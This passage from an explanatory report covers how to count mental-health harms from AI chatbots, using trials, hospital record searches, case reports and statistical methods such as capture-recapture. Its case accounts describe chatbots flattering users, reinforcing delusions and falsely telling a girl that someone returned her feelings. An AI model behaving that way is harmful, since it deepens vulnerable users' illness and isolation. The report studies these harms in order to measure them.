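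Other people never enter a trial. Guingrich and Graziano recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research, and accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 95% for their previous work there. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may struggle to maintain that rate. Kirk and colleagues recruited from the same site and removed people who failed attention checks. They describe their sample as a general population and warn that more vulnerable users may come to explicit harm. Dunn says it is still unknown whether chatbots help or hurt severely lonely people. The Therabot trial shows that researchers can recruit people with serious symptoms, but giving them a chatbot designed to help is much easier to justify than giving them one designed to flatter.

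Trials also protect the people in them. Kirk's participants talked for ten minutes at most, had weekly debriefings and could alert the researchers at any time. Dana talked for half the night, with no debriefings and no researchers to alert.

### Moving products and exposed controls

A company may change its chatbot during a study. Folk and Dunn's participants used whatever was available during the year. If isolation rises between the second and third surveys, the researchers cannot tell whether long use or a new model caused the increase unless they know which version each person used.

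Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running their own copy of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model. Nobody could update it during the trial, and they knew exactly what each participant received. However, it was far smaller than the leading commercial models of the time. They also found that newer models were becoming more relationship-seeking, so results from a fixed model go out of date.

Finding people who don't use chatbots is harder every year. A third of Kirk's participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the year before the trial. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, a five-week study of 149 people, the comparison group used the internet and AI as usual. This design can show whether encouraging people to use AI for support makes a difference, but it shrinks the measured effect of using it. If regular emotional use made 10%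 of people more isolated, and 90% of the encouraged group and 30% of the comparison group used a chatbot this way, the groups would differ by 6 percentage points instead of 10. Researchers would then need nearly three times as many participants to detect the difference.

Paying people to give up chatbots for a few months would create a cleaner comparison. But those who already depend on one could have withdrawal effects, so the researchers would have to watch for these in the comparison group.

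### A better average with more people worse off

Publishing only averages could hide a serious harm, even in a year-long study where no one dropped out and no one in the control group used the product. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for a year, another 1,000 do not, and researchers measure everyone's well-being on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Chatbot | No chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rose by 2 points | 980 | 0 |
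| Did not change | 0 | 995 |
| Fell by 20 points | 20 | 5 |
| Average change | +1.56 | −0.10 |

The average for chatbot users is (980 × 2 − 20 × 20) / 1,000 = 1.56. The researchers could truthfully report that the chatbot raised well-being by about 1.7 points compared with no chatbot, even though 2% of users deteriorated badly. That is four times the share in the other group, or 15 more people in every thousand.

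By the same reasoning, a null result can conceal serious harm to a small share of users. Kirk and colleagues estimated that relationship-seeking chatbots had no effect on average emotional health, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. If 2.5% of users had fallen by two standard deviations, a very large drop, and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen by only 0.05, which is at the edge of that interval. If one user in a thousand had fallen that far, the average would have fallen by 0.002, which is too small for any practical trial to detect.

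Researchers should therefore report how many people in each group got worse, along with the average, so that a regulator can weigh one against the other.

Scores vary from day to day, so researchers usually count a change as reliable only if measurement error would produce one that large in fewer than 5% of people. Half of these errors look like deterioration, so in a group of 1,000 people whose well-being has not changed, about 25 will seem to have become reliably worse. That is more than the 20 real cases in the example.

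With these false cases added, the researchers would count roughly 45 people as having deteriorated with the chatbot and 30 without it. The difference is still 15, but chance could now plausibly explain it. Measuring everyone twice at the start and twice at the end would remove many of the false cases. So would calling the 75 people who seem to have got worse and asking what happened.

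## What do hospital records and clinicians add?

Hospitals see outcomes that developers can only guess at. When a user is hospitalized for psychosis, the company sees only that her messages have stopped. Her clinicians observe her illness, have her drug test results and often meet her family. But they rarely see the conversations, and they learn that she used a chatbot only if they ask or someone mentions it.

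A hospital can search the notes its staff have already written (passive monitoring) or ask every new patient about chatbots (active inquiry).

### Ten million notes in Denmark

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later searched the records of the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services, which serve about 1.4 million people. Aarhus University's *New research* summarises the results.

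The search covered 53,974 patients and 10.7 million notes from September 2022 to June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten ChatGPT-generated misspellings of each, such as "chatbox" and "Chat GTP".

The terms appeared in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, settled disagreements by discussion, and judged that 38 patients' notes were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The largest groups were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). Another 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to understand a diagnosis or feel less lonely.

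The researchers point out that staff had not systematically asked patients about chatbots and that the search terms were narrow. The search would have missed a note that a patient "talks to Replika all night". They therefore warn against treating 38 in 53,974, or 0.07%, as a rate of harm. Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg". Notes describing possible harm became more common over the period, but he thinks staff awareness explains part of the rise.

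The 38 patients could also include some whom chatbots did not harm. A patient who asked a chatbot about suicide methods was counted, even though they might have found the same information with a search engine.

### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI, and Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the centre's records to count these patients. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that the search covered 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026.

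The preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes the method. The researchers searched for keywords that included "AI" as well as "ChatGPT", and kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis. Three raters then read the notes. Of the 73 patients who remained:

- 28 had "AI psychosis", meaning psychosis that the raters linked to chatbot use;
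- 17 had used AI in ways that seemed neutral;
- 28 had delusions about AI, but their notes contained no evidence that they had used it.

The 28 cases of AI psychosis are 0.013% of all the patients. This figure doesn't measure the risk to chatbot users or the share of psychosis that involves chatbots, because the denominator includes everyone seen for anxiety or insomnia, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot. If 3% of the patients had psychosis, for example, the 28 cases would be about 0.4% of the patients with psychosis.

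The Danish figure is five times higher than the Vanderbilt figure mainly because it covers more kinds of harm. For delusions alone, the Danish search found 20 cases per 100,000 patients and the Vanderbilt search found 13, a difference that chance could explain. The similar rates give some confidence in how the two teams read the notes, but they are not evidence that either team found most of the cases, since both relied on what staff happened to write down.

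Among the patients with AI psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the investigators, thinks people in the early stages are vulnerable because their experiences confuse them and they are "hungry for answers". She may be right, but first-episode patients are also mostly young, and young people confide in chatbots more. Clinicians also tend to take a fuller history from new patients than from long-standing ones, and a long-standing patient whom nobody asked about chatbots would have been counted in the comparison group.

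Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that received a sycophantic update in 2025. About 57% of the study period fell after that release, so an even spread would have produced about 16 cases. The excess is consistent with GPT-4o being worse than its predecessors, but chatbot use and press coverage also grew over those two years.

### Asking everyone

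In August 2025 the psychiatrist Thomas Pollak, of King's College London, said clinicians should ask patients with a history of psychosis about their use of AI, but seldom did (Hart, 2025, *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*). Patients may not raise it themselves. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of young Americans, found that 63% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

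For six months, a psychotherapy clinic at the university hospital in Essen, Germany, asked new patients whether they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) report in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* that 812 of 1,048 patients answered, and 245 of those 812 (30%) said they had.

| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt | Essen |
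|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Word search of notes | Word search of notes | Question to new patients |
| Period | Sept 2022 to June 2025 | Dec 2022 to April 2026 | Oct 2025 to March 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 | 812 who answered |
| Chatbot use | Mentioned for 126 (0.23%) | 45, counting only patients with psychosis | 245 (30%) |
| Possible harm | 38 | 28 | No direct question |

Asking uncovered chatbot use about 130 times as often as the Danish search did. That ratio exaggerates the benefit of asking, because the Danish period began before ChatGPT existed and ended before the German one started. A lower estimate of use gives a fairer comparison. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that 5% of 428 US students surveyed in early 2024 had sought mental health support from a chatbot. The same share of the Danish patients would be about 2,700 people.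 The notes mention chatbots, for any purpose, in 126 cases, less than 5% of that number.

This is a rough guide to how much use the notes missed. They may have missed a smaller share of the harm, because a psychiatrist who hears that ChatGPT confirmed a patient's delusion is more likely to write it down than one who hears that it helped with a shopping list.

The Essen study asked about use and satisfaction, so it can't settle how much harm goes unrecorded. Of the 121 patients who said they had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, 82 had not found it helpful, but the question did not offer "harmful" as an answer, so it is unclear whether any of them were harmed. The clearest hints come from an open question that 100 patients answered. One patient with bulimia was using a chatbot to lose weight, and another admitted to using one "really way too much". A third, while planning a suicide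 attempt, had used a chatbot to have someone to talk to, and that conversation could have done good or harm.

The study also provides little evidence about psychosis, since only five of the patients had a psychotic disorder. To compare the two methods properly, a hospital would have to ask a random half of its new patients about specific harms and search the notes of the other half.

### What to ask at intake

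The Essen question, whether the patient had ever consulted a chatbot about mental health, would have missed some of the people it is most important to find. Dana, for example, first used her chatbot for job applications and later asked it about a former colleague's posts, and she didn't think of either use as being about mental health.

Shah and Morrin suggest asking more broadly which models the patient uses, what for, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) recommends making such a "technological history" a standard part of psychiatric assessment. Sheffield also wants psychiatrists to ask regularly about AI use, because it might be leading patients to isolate themselves.

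Even patients who mention using a chatbot may not tell the clinician what it said. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots alongside their care, notes that in some reported cases the clinician knew the patient used a chatbot but not what the conversations contained. Clinicians could therefore ask what the chatbot said about the patient's main worry and whether the patient would show them the conversation.

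If a hospital asked everyone the same questions, it could also compare groups of patients. Suppose 80 of 200 people with a first episode of psychosis had used a chatbot heavily at night in the three months before they fell ill, and 50 of 200 patients of the same age with other problems had done so over a similar period:

odds ratio = (80 / 120) / (50 / 150) = 2

The odds of heavy night-time use would be twice as high in the psychosis group, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. But emerging psychosis could itself lead to heavy use, because people who are becoming psychotic often sleep badly and have few others to talk to at night. To find out which came first, the clinicians would need to date both the first symptoms and the start of heavy use.

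### How clinicians judge a single case

Clinicians can record when symptoms developed relative to a person's use of an AI product. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a Danish man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis, then turned to discussing deeply personal matters with it. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them.

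The order of events fits a chatbot effect, but in a heavy user it could also be a coincidence. Clinicians therefore look for other causes. This man had no personal or family history of mental illness, no physical illness and no drug use, so his case is stronger than most. However, a healthy person his age can have a first manic episode without any chatbot involvement.

Few other published cases are as free of rival explanations. Ms. A, whose relapse Pierre and colleagues report, first used GPT-4o after 36 hours without sleep while on call. She was also taking stimulants and antidepressants and had a family history of mental health problems, according to PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion*. Caldwell and Ho (2025), in *Machine madness*, describe a patient who had a substance-induced psychosis at the same time.

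The role of sleep loss is especially hard to separate from the chatbot's. Ms. A was already short of sleep when she started using the chatbot, so it did not cause her first sleepless night, but she then spent another night talking to it. A chatbot that keeps someone awake could help bring on psychosis even if every reply is sensible.

A chat log can show who introduced an idea. Ms. A asked ChatGPT whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She pressed it to "unlock" information about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her at one point that it could never replace her real brother, but it later encouraged her. A reader would need to see both the warning and the encouragement to judge fairly how much it was to blame.

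Aquilina reports that the parents of the 13-year-old girl with mania found the chatbot log after confiscating her phone. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its answers suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and a racing heart, so her doctors looked extensively for a physical illness. If her parents had not found the log, the doctors might have treated her without learning about the conversations.

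Chat logs are more informative alongside medical records, which can show whether a patient's symptoms began before the messages. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a planned study in which researchers there and at Stanford will compare patients' logs with their psychiatric history and treatment.

The last clue is whether symptoms ease when use stops. The Stanford psychiatrist Nina Vasan told Hart that stepping away can bring significant improvement, though it can also feel like a bereavement. As in the hospital cases described earlier, this clue is hard to interpret because treatment could also explain the improvement. Østergaard's patient received benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, and recovered gradually after he went home. Seven months later he had no symptoms and a full-time job. His recovery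 makes a long-term psychotic illness less likely, but it doesn't show what caused the episode, because episodes of mania usually end whatever triggered them.

### Cause, amplifier or subject matter

Østergaard thinks the Danish man's illness supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, even in someone with no known vulnerability. Others give chatbots a smaller role. The psychiatrist John Torous, in Harvard University's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), considers it "very rare" for AI to set off psychosis. In the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis*, Taylor, the university's chair of psychiatry, compares a chatbot to a strong drug or a break-up, which can trigger psychosis in someone already vulnerable.

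A chatbot may also be only the subject of a delusion. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that people with psychosis have worked the latest technology into their delusions for over a century. Most of the 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it probably fit this pattern. The review adds that a chatbot's humanlike manner may make people more likely to form delusions about it.

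The Vanderbilt raters assigned the chatbot one of four roles in each of 28 cases of AI psychosis. They judged it an amplifier, which worsened existing symptoms, in 18 cases and the object of the delusion in six. In the other four, they judged it either a catalyst, which set off new symptoms, or a co-author. A co-author helps develop the delusional story and encourages the person to act on it, as when a chatbot reinforced a British teenager's claim to be an assassin before he broke into Windsor Castle in 2021.

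These ratings favour Torous's view, but they depend on knowing when symptoms began. Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode, and the raters named the chatbot as the catalyst in four cases at most. So in at least 13 first episodes, they must have given the chatbot a role other than catalyst. Psychosis often develops over months before anyone seeks help, and a busy clinician may record only roughly when it began. The rating system also has not been clinically validated.

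Torous also cites the absence of a wave of patients arriving at hospital and saying that AI caused their illness. This would be good evidence against an epidemic of obvious cases, but it is weaker evidence about hidden ones because it depends on patients identifying AI as the cause.

Part of the disagreement is hard to test. In Hart's article, Torous says that a chatbot is unlikely to induce psychosis without other risk factors, but that people may not know they have such risk factors. Anyone who falls ill without a known risk factor, like the Danish man, can be assumed to have had an unknown one. Researchers could test a narrower claim, such as that people with no family history of psychosis fall ill more often when they use chatbots heavily.

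The distinction between catalysts and amplifiers is not very important for counting harm. If a chatbot turns a passing suspicion into a conviction that puts someone in hospital, the worsening is an adverse effect. All 18 of Vanderbilt's amplifier cases would therefore count, if the raters were right. But *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of possible mechanisms, concludes that no published case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion, and considers it an open question whether AI triggers psychosis, amplifies it or is merely absorbed into it.

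### Should "AI psychosis" be a diagnosis?

Au Yeung and colleagues weigh the case for recognising a separate condition. A shared definition would help researchers count the same thing, and clinicians might be more likely to ask about chatbots if the condition had a name. They cite gaming disorder, which became better known after the World Health Organization added it to its classification of diseases in 2018. They also argue that the cases look unusual because patients mostly have delusions, with few hallucinations and little disordered speech, and because the chatbot helps to build the delusion, which a television set cannot do.

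However, existing diagnoses already let a clinician record chatbot use as something that brought on or prolonged an illness. The name also implies a cause that nobody has proved, which is why Au Yeung and colleagues prefer "AI-associated psychosis". They also worry that a label centred on psychosis would draw attention away from other harms. The two record searches support this concern. Only 11 of the 38 Danish patients were classed mainly under delusions, and the Vanderbilt search would have excluded most of the others because it required a diagnosis that included psychosis.

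A hospital could add a tick-box for chatbot involvement to the record, whatever the diagnosis, and get much of the benefit without settling the argument. A later search would then find the patient however the clinician had spelled "ChatGPT". The box would be useful only if staff asked every patient, because otherwise an empty box could mean either that no chatbot was involved or that nobody asked.

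### People and harms that clinics never see

Many harmed users never reach a psychiatric service. Only about a fifth of the accounts sent to the support group described earlier mentioned a hospital admission. Some users instead see a family doctor about insomnia, and others die without having sought help. A region with few psychiatrists could therefore record fewer cases than its neighbour even if more people there were harmed.

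Some harms would not appear in the records even if everyone went to a clinic. Morrin lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot. He also describes users who report a "spiritual awakening", which clinicians do not recognise as mental illness but can profoundly unsettle a person's life. Any of these may come before a breakdown or go on for years without one.

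Dana had lost two close friends by April, but a psychiatrist would have had no reason to see her until her suspicions became alarming. By then, hardly anyone was left to notice and persuade her to go. If she did reach a clinic, the notes would probably record a delusion about a former colleague and perhaps mention the chatbot. They might include the lost friendships as a line of social history, or leave them out.

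## How can a rare harm be counted when no single method sees it all?

Complaint logs, flags, surveys, follow-up studies and clinics each find some of the people a chatbot has harmed. Adding their counts together would include some people twice and miss anyone no method found. There are better ways to combine the counts, but each depends on assumptions that can fail.

The methods first have to count the same thing. Mengesha and colleagues suggest settling in advance who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and what period the count covers. For example, a company might ask how many American adults who confide in a chatbot every week develop a delusion within a year. It would have to sort its complaints and any clinic records by that definition before comparing them.

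### When a study finds no cases

Suppose researchers examine n people and find that none has been harmed. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nobody is the one that gives a 5% chance of it:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is very close to p = 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a new operation. The rule works for groups of more than 30.

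MIT and OpenAI's four-week trial had 981 participants. If researchers looked carefully for psychosis in a trial of that size and found no cases, the rate could still be as high as 3/981, or 0.31%. Among ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be 3.7 million people.

The rule assumes that the researchers would recognise every case. If their questionnaire detects only half of them, the limit doubles to 0.61%.

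What n counts also matters. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) checked how the mental health chatbot Ash responds to users at risk of suicide or self-harm. Four of the six authors work for the company that makes Ash. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found none in which Ash had failed to offer crisis resources to someone who needed them. Here n is all 600 conversations, so by the 3/n rule, such failures could occur in up to 0.5% of all conversations.

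But only six of the 600 conversations involved any such risk, and Ash could not have failed in this way in the other 594. The failure rate for users in danger therefore has to be estimated from those six. That is too few for the 3/n rule, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%, compared with one in 200 for all conversations.

### How many people a study needs

The same formula gives the number of people needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one case. For a harm that affects 0.07% of users, the share that OpenAI flagged for possible psychosis or mania in a week:

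n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0007) ≈ 4,300

A study of 4,300 people would contain three cases on average, enough to show that the harm exists but far too few to measure how common it is. To estimate the rate to within a fifth of its true value, researchers would need about 96 cases, which would require studying about 137,000 people.

Showing that a product raises the rate of a harm is harder still, because some people would develop the problem anyway. About 0.027% of adults develop a psychotic disorder each year. Suppose researchers want to find out whether a chatbot doubles that rate. Let p₀ be the yearly rate without the chatbot (0.00027), p₁ the rate with it (0.00054), and n the number of people in each group. The usual formula is:

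n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)² ≈ 87,000

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the chatbot has no effect. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a doubling if there is one. With 87,000 people in each group, the researchers would expect about 23 cases without the chatbot and 47 with it.

These are the numbers needed at the end of the year. In Folk and Dunn's 12-month study of companionship and loneliness, 46% of participants answered all four surveys. With similar losses, researchers would have to recruit about 190,000 people for each group.

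Detecting a smaller effect requires far larger groups. If the chatbot raised the rate by a tenth, which would still mean 27,000 extra cases a year among a billion users, each group would need about 6.1 million people. No one will interview that many people, so such a study would have to use existing health records.

Researchers could reduce the number of people they need in two ways, but each has a drawback. They could compare users with a published background rate instead of a second group, in which case about 37,000 users would be enough to detect a doubling. But published rates of psychosis vary so much between places that an apparent doubling could result from choosing the wrong rate. They could also study only people at high risk. Among people ten times as likely as average to develop psychosis, about 8,700 in each group would be enough, though the result might not apply to anyone else.

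### Interviewing flagged and unflagged users

A company can estimate how many of its users have a problem without interviewing all of them. In two-stage sampling, it uses a cheap method to divide users into groups, then interviews a random sample from each group.

Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of a million users. Interviewers see 200 of the flagged users and find that 80 have been harmed. They also see 2,000 of the 998,000 unflagged users and find four. These figures are invented. Let F and U be the numbers of flagged and unflagged users, and f and u the shares of each group whom the interviewers find to be harmed:

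harmed users = F × f + U × u

= 2,000 × 80/200 + 998,000 × 4/2,000

= 800 + 1,996 ≈ 2,800

On this estimate, the flags identified 800 of 2,800 harmed users, or 29%, and missed the other 2,000. Their positive predictive value of 40% is the share of flagged users who were harmed, so it doesn't measure how many harmed users the flags missed.

The estimate of harmed users without a flag is uncertain because it rests on only four cases. If the company repeated the exercise with a new sample, it could easily find two or seven. The 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from about 540 to 5,100 users. The number of harmed users with a flag is much more certain, at 800 give or take about 130. The flags may therefore have caught as few as 14% of harmed users or as many as 60%.

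Interviewers' mistakes matter for the same reason. An interviewer who wrongly identifies one healthy person in a thousand as harmed would produce two of the four cases. A second interviewer who doesn't know the first one's conclusions should therefore see all four people, along with some whom the first judged to be well.

To estimate how many of the 2,800 adverse events the chatbot caused, the company would need to conduct the same interviews with similar people who don't use it.

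### Looking harder where the risk is higher

Interviewing four times as many people would roughly halve the width of the interval. A cheaper remedy is to choose the interviewees more cleverly.

Suppose the company takes the 20,000 unflagged users with the highest classifier scores and interviews 500 of them. It uses its other 1,500 interviews on the remaining 978,000 users. It finds 45 harmed people among the 500 interviewed in the first group and none among the 1,500 in the second.

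Each person interviewed in the first group represents 40 users (20,000 / 500), so the 45 cases represent 1,800 harmed users, with an interval of about 1,400 to 2,400. In the second group, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 3/1,500 × 978,000, or about 2,000 harmed users. Adding the two ranges gives a total of roughly 1,400 to 4,300 harmed users without a flag. This interval is more than a third narrower than the previous one, with the same number of interviews (2,000).

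Pinterest uses this approach every day to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). An item is more likely to enter the sample if many people have seen it or if an existing safety model gives it a high risk score. A language model then checks each sampled item against the policy. Pinterest weights each item by one divided by its chance of selection to correct for oversampling risky items.

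Using the risk scores raised the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation, it narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%.

If the scores get worse, the interval widens but the estimate stays right on average. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the scores in their simulation, the interval grew by 63% and the bias stayed below 0.3%. A company can therefore choose interviewees with a classifier it doesn't fully trust, as long as every user has some chance of selection.

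However, tilting the sample too far toward high-scoring users makes the estimate less precise. In the simulation, the most aggressive version gave an interval 2.9 times as wide as a moderate version did. The invented example shows why. If the company interviewed only 100 of the 978,000 low-scoring users, each would represent 9,780 users, and a single unexpected case would more than triple the estimate.

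The weights are essential because a sample chosen to include more rare cases doesn't represent ordinary traffic. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) used a language model to label risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot replies, and checked the labels on 644 replies selected partly to include enough rare cases. The model agreed with a human 92.4% of the time. The paper notes that this figure describes the targeted sample, so it doesn't show how accurate the labels would be in ordinary traffic.

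### Leaving out people who screen negative

Nearly all the cases turn up among people who screen positive, so a survey may interview only them. England's official survey of mental health does this for psychosis. Brown, Liubertiene and colleagues report in *Psychotic Disorder* that 678 people, a tenth of those surveyed in 2023/4, met at least one screening criterion, such as hearing voices or taking an antipsychotic. Clinically trained interviewers examined only 276 of them, because some refused a further interview and others could not be reached.

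The survey found 16 cases and, after adjusting for the people it had not examined, estimated that 0.4% of adults had had a psychotic disorder in the past year (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 0.7%). It counted everyone who screened negative as free of psychosis, even if a later examination suggested otherwise. In the invented chatbot example, the same rule would have left 2,000 of the 2,800 harmed users out of the count. A psychosis screen with questions about voices, medication and hospital stays probably misses a much smaller share, but the survey cannot show how much smaller.

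Australian researchers avoided this assumption by interviewing 164 people who had screened negative for psychosis as well as 1,825 who had screened positive, all in contact with mental health services (Morgan, McGrath and colleagues, *Psychosis prevalence and physical, metabolic and cognitive co-morbidity*, 2014). With so few screen-negative interviews, the 3/n rule would have allowed a psychosis rate of up to 1.8% among people who screened negative, even if none of the 164 had been psychotic.

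The English survey's great advantage over clinic records is that it covers people at home, including those who don't use the health service (NatCen, *New research shows no increase in the proportion of adults in England*, 2025). It also shows that a direct question would have worked badly, because only 37% of the people whom interviewers found to have had a psychotic disorder in the past year thought they had ever had one.

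### An audit in two stages

In their audit of Ash, Stamatis and colleagues combined a random sample of 600 conversations with a targeted search. A language model searched 20,000 conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm and flagged 800. Ash's safety classifier had already flagged 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. They confirmed a risk in 80, and in three of those, all about self-harm, Ash had not given the user any crisis resources.

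The 20,000 conversations contained at least three failures, and the random sample is consistent with up to about 100 (0.5% of 20,000). Stamatis and colleagues narrow this range to between three and about five and a half. The language model had marked all six of the risky conversations in the random sample, so they reason that its sensitivity is probably at least 54%. At that sensitivity, the three failures found would imply at most 3/0.54 in total.

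This assumes that Ash fails no more often in the conversations the language model misses than in the ones it marks. That may be wrong, because different programs may misread the same language. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of danger, and Ash's safety classifier missed it. If the chatbot and the language model also missed a code like that, the failure would be counted only if the conversation happened to fall in the random sample.

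### People who appear on two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching some more. If 5% of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 5% of all the fish. Epidemiologists do the same with lists of patients and call it capture-recapture.

Suppose 120 people have complained that a chatbot harmed them, clinics have recorded 200 people harmed by it, and six people are on both lists. These numbers are also invented. Let A and B be the lengths of the two lists, M the number of people on both, and N the total number harmed. Six of the 120 complainants, or 5%, reached a clinic. If clinics also saw 5% of all harmed people, then:

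N = A × B / M = 120 × 200 / 6 = 4,000

This simple estimate tends to be too high when few people are on both lists. A version for small samples, the Chapman estimator, corrects for this:

N = (A + 1)(B + 1) / (M + 1) − 1 = 121 × 201 / 7 − 1 ≈ 3,470

The two lists contain only 314 different people, so about nine in ten of those harmed would be on neither. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 1,800 to 6,700, because the estimate depends heavily on the six people found on both lists. A clerical error can distort the estimate just as much. If three of the six complained under a nickname or a different email address, and nobody matched them to their clinic records, the simple estimate would double to 8,000.

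The method also requires that both lists cover the same group of people over the same period, and that everyone on them is a real case. The hardest assumption to satisfy is independence, which means that being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other.

Complaints and clinic visits are probably not independent, since a worried mother may both take her son to hospital and write to the company. If complainants are twice as likely as other harmed people to reach a clinic, the overlap is twice as large as it should be and the estimate is half the true number. In the example, six matches would then mean that about 8,000 people were harmed, not 4,000.

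The estimate can also be too high. Someone in hospital with psychosis may be too ill to complain about the chatbot, or may still regard it as a friend. If complainants are half as likely as others to reach a clinic, the estimate of 4,000 is twice the true number. Researchers cannot tell from the two lists alone whether the estimate is too high or too low.

Another problem is that the estimate leaves out harmed people who have almost no chance of appearing on either list, and there may be many of them. Dana was in this position in June, when she had no complaint about her conversations and no reason to see a psychiatrist.

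### Why a third list may not help

A review of French health databases, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends using at least three lists, because researchers cannot tell from two alone whether they depend on each other. With three, researchers can check whether the first two lists overlap more than expected among people on the third. But the number of people on none of the lists is still unknown, and different assumptions about it can give very different totals.

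*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) shows how widely estimates can differ between models that fit the same data. It used three lists, from drug treatment, arrests and probation, containing 192,551 people in England who used heroin or crack cocaine in 2009–10. Four statistical models fitted the overlaps between the lists perfectly but estimated the total number of users at 288,000, 373,000, 404,000 and 927,000. The usual rule for choosing among such models would have picked the one that gave 927,000, a figure experts considered impossible.

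Referrals caused much of the trouble. Courts and probation officers send people to drug treatment, so a person on both lists may be on the treatment list because of a referral. Jones and colleagues compare this to setting aside some fish from the first catch and counting them again in the second.

AI companies would create the same problem if their chatbots sensibly urged flagged users to see a doctor. Some of those users would then appear in clinic records because of the flag. The overlap between flags and clinic records would grow, and the estimated number of harmed people would fall, even if the harm had not changed. A company would at least need to record whom it had referred.

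### Making one list a random sample

Researchers can guarantee that the two lists are independent by making one of them a random sample of people whom they examine, because being in the sample then cannot depend on having complained. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, call this random sample an anchor stream. The other list does not have to be representative.

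The method has a second benefit when the existing list contains errors. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts*, wanted to know how many women in Atlanta had had a recurrence of breast cancer. They had routine reports of recurrences, some possibly mistaken, and they added a random sample of 200 patients whose medical records were checked by trained staff. Their formula, in words, is:

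total cases = (reported cases × share of reports that are right) + (unreported cases found in the sample / share of people sampled)

This is the same calculation as for the two-stage sample of chatbot users, where 40% of 2,000 flags gives 800, and dividing the four unflagged cases by the share of unflagged users interviewed gives 1,996. A company with both flags and complaints could merge them into one list and apply the same formula without knowing how the two depend on each other.

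Counting a rare harm still requires a large sample. A random sample of 200 chatbot users would probably contain no cases of a harm that affected one user in a thousand.

### Miscarriages after a flu vaccine

Vaccine regulators have used overlapping lists in practice. In November 2009, Taiwan began vaccinating people against H1N1 influenza and gave pregnant women priority. Anyone could report a problem to a national system, and doctors investigated each report. The government also linked computerised vaccination records to diagnoses in its national health insurance database.

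*Adverse Events Following Pandemic A (H1N1) 2009 Monovalent Vaccines in Pregnant Women* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared miscarriages in a voluntary reporting system with those in linked records. The reporting system had 16, the linked records had 135, and six were in both. The Chapman estimator gave a total of 329, with an interval of 196 to 553. Voluntary reports had therefore captured about 5% of that estimated total, close to the median of 6% found for drug reactions.

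The 329 miscarriages among the 14,474 pregnant women who had received the vaccine amount to 2.3 per 100 pregnancies. The background rate in Taiwan was 12.8 per 100.

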